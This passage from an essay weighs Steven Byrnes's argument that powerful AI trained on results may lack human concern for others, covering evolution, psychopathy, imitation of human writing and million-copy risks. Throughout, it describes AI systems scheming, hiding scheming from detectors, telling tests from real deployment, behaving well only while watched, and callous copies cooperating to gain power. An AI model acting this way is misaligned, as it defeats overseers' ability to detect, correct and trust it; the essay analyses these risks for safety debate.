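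Twin and genomic studies suggest that this will be difficult. Thousands of genetic variants seem to have tiny effects on empathy, so there is no simple list of settings to copy. More seriously, studies of variation leave out whatever everyone has in common. An engineer might learn from them what happens when sympathy is a little stronger or weaker, but a machine has no sympathy to adjust. The engineer would first need to know how the human brain produces sympathy, and Byrnes calls his own account of that a sketch. In his favourite version of the plan, the AI mainly tries to work out the truth and tell people. He says he hates this version and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

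### Most people care, but they share one design

This may be too gloomy, since the only process that has produced human-level intelligence produced mostly people who care about others, without anyone trying to make them kind. Byrnes himself defends human decency with a hypothetical case. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter in a remote house during a blizzard, and nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, go and wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes thinks over 90% of people in Alice's place would comfort her.

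A reader replied that this shows only the strength of parental instinct, and that history is full of people who treated others cruelly because it was convenient or fun. The reader agreed that people care about others for their own sake, but thought this motive was weak compared with other motives. The kidney donors are some evidence for Byrnes's view, but they are very rare. Still, most people would prefer an AI about as considerate as the average person to one that didn't care at all.

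The best answer to this objection is that people are not independent examples of what a mind can be like. They have nearly the same genes and the same kind of brain, and most of them grew up in families. Suppose we have no idea how often new designs for a mind turn out kind, so that every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After s successes in n trials, a standard formula gives the chance of success on the next trial as:

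(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If 99 out of 100 people care, and each person counts as a separate trial, the chance that the next mind will care is 100/102, or 98%. If all of humanity counts as one trial of one design, the chance is only 2/3, which leaves considerable doubt. Someone who started with a strong opinion about unfamiliar minds would get a different answer.

We can't infer the failure rate of AI from the rate of psychopathy, because psychopaths are small variations on a design that usually works. If one car in a hundred from a good factory has faulty brakes, we learn very little about cars from a new factory whose engineers have never made brakes. So the fact that 1% of people are callous and 99% are not gives us no reason to expect either uncaring or kind machines.

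Psychopathy might still show how fragile kindness is. Most callous people have no obvious brain damage, and many think about as well as other people. If small genetic differences and a bad start in life can greatly weaken concern for others while leaving intelligence nearly intact, an AI system with a completely different design could easily lack that concern. This is a fair argument for caution, but it depends on how much concern most callous people have lost. If concern is measured on a continuous scale, they may have kept a good deal of it.

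### What developers can do that evolution could not

Unlike evolution, which had no aims, developers can decide that they want a considerate system, choose examples of considerate behaviour, and change their methods when something goes wrong. Natural selection gets little more information from a person's whole life than how many descendants it produced, whereas a developer can correct a model many times in an afternoon. Developers can also read everything a model writes, copy it, put the copies in different situations, and look for signs of bad intentions in its activations, which nobody could do with the charming patients who fooled the staff at Cleckley's hospital.

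Evolution also gave humans many traits that developers have no reason to copy. *The Selfish Machine* makes this point about the fear that AI will treat people as people have treated gorillas. Natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and most organisms will destroy a rival if they can get away with it. An AI that did not come from this process may have no urge to dominate anyone. If so, the analogy with evolution exaggerates the danger in this respect, even if it is right about kindness.

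A system can do harm without an urge to dominate. On Byrnes's account, an ordinary goal and a thorough search for ways to achieve it are enough, because other people's wishes will sometimes be in the way. Competition could also return in a new form if companies keep and copy the systems that earn the most money and discard the rest. The systems that spread would then be the ones good at earning money, whatever else they are like.

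A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made a hopeful case. People had to seem like good allies, and most became good allies because pretending to care about friends while exploiting them usually fails in the end. The reader added that the best way to convince a cult of your devotion is to become a true believer. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than villagers can watch each other, so similar pressure should work at least as well on machines.

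According to Byrnes, that pressure made people sincere because evolution could not give them a direct, ruthless desire for many grandchildren, and because they weren't good enough at long-term planning to have used one well. A sufficiently clever schemer could notice whatever an honest person does to succeed and do the same. He thinks keeping up a pretence isn't hard, since people can talk about the characters in a television programme and then about the actors without getting confused. He suggests that lying tires most people emotionally rather than intellectually. The human evidence partly fits this, because many psychopaths get into trouble through impatience, and a machine need not be impatient.

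The two processes also differ in timing. Evolution mostly shaped the human brain before people could reason about their own training, and individuals learned the rest during their lives. Developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so if caring ever reduces the system's reward, later training could weaken it. Byrnes adds that developers normally write the reward function themselves instead of using a blind search to find one. They therefore won't get social instincts by chance, as people did through evolution, but they could write them in if they learn how.

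Looking inside the system is harder to dismiss, and Byrnes admits that his argument assumes nobody can do it well. If developers could, he thinks they would find the system scheming and have two bad options. Training a new copy the same way would produce the same result, and training the system until the signs of scheming disappeared might only teach it to hide them. Experiments with copies have a similar weakness, since a clever system may be able to tell a test from real life.

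His reply passes over the first option too quickly. A company that can reliably detect scheming doesn't have to train the next system in the same way. It can try another method and use the detector only to check the results. This would be slow, and if the company tried enough methods, it might eventually pick a system whose scheming the detector had missed. But slow progress with a good test is much better than anything evolution had. It is uncertain whether the test will be good. Researchers have found internal features that control hostile behaviour in language models, but in at least one study apparent cures only hid the problem.

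Another reader pointed out that selling AI to the public gives developers an incentive to work on this, because customers won't want home robots that harm them. But customers can see little beyond a system's conduct, so they would be just as happy with one that behaved well only while it had to.

Attempts to teach concern can also backfire, as the programme at Penetanguishene may have done. Unlike a hospital with a patient, developers can discard a model that turns out badly, but only if they notice the problem.

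### Learning from people's writing

Pretraining on human writing gives language models an advantage that neither newborn babies nor Byrnes's planning machines have. Most of that writing comes from people who care about somebody, so a model learns how decent people act in all sorts of situations, including many no developer would have thought of. If developers later teach such a model to plan, it may plan as a decent person would.

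Byrnes accepts that this works for now, but he doubts it will keep working for systems that go on learning long after the human examples have run out. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world, where they have the equivalent of thousands of years to invent new sciences. People did something like this without outside help between 30,000 BC and today. The models would need some way to decide which of their new ideas were worth keeping, or errors would build up. Byrnes thinks the only reliable way is to check whether ideas achieve some goal, and that what the models learned this way would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

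Byrnes also doubts that imitation could produce inventions of this kind. A language model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can learn the process that changed Joe during that month well enough to invent a new subject by itself. This is a forecast about ability, and his worry about values could be right even if the forecast is wrong.

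One reader thought that developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing to train it on good conduct during later training. Arithmetic partly supports this idea. If the original training is one unit and the next 99 units train only for results, the original makes up just 1% of the total. If 5% of the new training is about good conduct, the share that encourages good conduct is (1 + 0.05 × 99)/100, or about 6%, and it never falls below 5% if that mix continues.

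It is unclear whether 5% would be enough, because 5% of the training doesn't necessarily have 5% of the influence. A small amount of bad training can cause emergent misalignment, and a small amount of good training can undo it. The 5% would also have to compete with training that pushed against decency whenever it got in the way of results. The reader put the chance of ending up with nice AIs above 50%, but was less sure about superintelligence.

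Byrnes says what evidence would count against his view. If a company trained a powerful model only by rewarding results, with no imitation at all, and the model was not psychopathic, he would "DEFINITELY feel confused". He would probably also feel confused if such training had made a model's reasoning unreadable in any language and the model still behaved well. He already expects a model that learned mostly from human writing to behave well, so such a model can't settle the disagreement.

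A model that learns kindness by imitating human writing may not stay kind. That writing also includes con men, villains and flatterers, and emergent misalignment suggests that a model can switch to one of those characters after fairly little training. A model that copied the conduct of kind people in every situation would be very useful, but it might still lack their concern for others.

### One person in a hundred, or a million copies

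Even a low rate of failure could be more serious in machines than in people. Suppose each person has a one in a hundred chance of being callous, independently of everyone else. A city of a million would then almost certainly have between 9,700 and 10,300 callous residents. The roughly 990,000 others can lock their doors, warn their friends and employ police. Yupik hunters could push a *kunlangeta* off the ice because most of them were not like him.

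Now suppose that a company trains one model, with a 1% chance that it turns out callous, and runs a million copies. The average number of callous copies is again 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero, with a 99% chance, or a million, with a 1% chance. If all the copies are callous, there are no decent ones to restrain them, and any copies the company uses to check the model's work have the same fault.

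Callous copies of an AI might also cooperate better than callous people do. A human exploiter wants money or status for himself, so he has reason to cheat other exploiters. If an AI's goal is a certain outcome, such as more steel being produced, its copies all share that goal and have little reason to betray one another. They would have more reason if each copy's goal were to own the steel. Byrnes mentions this possibility but has no opinion about which kind of goal to expect. He thinks that anyone who could make one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly make a million. These AIs could share knowledge directly and think faster than any person.

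The comparison with people is not entirely comforting, because the kind majority doesn't always restrain the callous minority, even though each callous person is mortal and can be in only one place. Byrnes points out that Stalin, a single human-level mind, gained control of about 200 million people.

Using several models would help if their faults were independent. If each of ten models had a 1% chance of being callous, the chance that all ten were callous would be 1 in 10²⁰, although the chance that at least one was would rise to about 10%. But companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so a mistake in one may well appear in the others, and ten models that shared a mistaken method would be little safer than one. Another reader suggested that other agents would recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them, so ruthless AIs wouldn't gain much power.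 Byrnes answered that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, and that a clever one would cooperate for as long as that served its interests.

Copies of a model don't always behave identically. Llama-3.3-70B became dangerous during one long conversation, while other copies were presumably giving ordinary advice. If a fault appears at random in 1% of conversations, the failures will be scattered much as they are among people, and working copies may catch some of them. The worst faults would be those that a shared event, such as a piece of news or a sign that nobody was watching any more, could trigger in every copy at once.

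Copying has advantages too. If the model cares about people, or at least reliably behaves as if it did, then all million copies do too, which has never been true of everyone in a human city. Carefully testing one copy also tests the rest, and a repair to one can reach all of them the same day. This makes it worth spending far more on testing a model before release than anyone could spend on testing a person, though a mistake in the test would also do correspondingly more harm.
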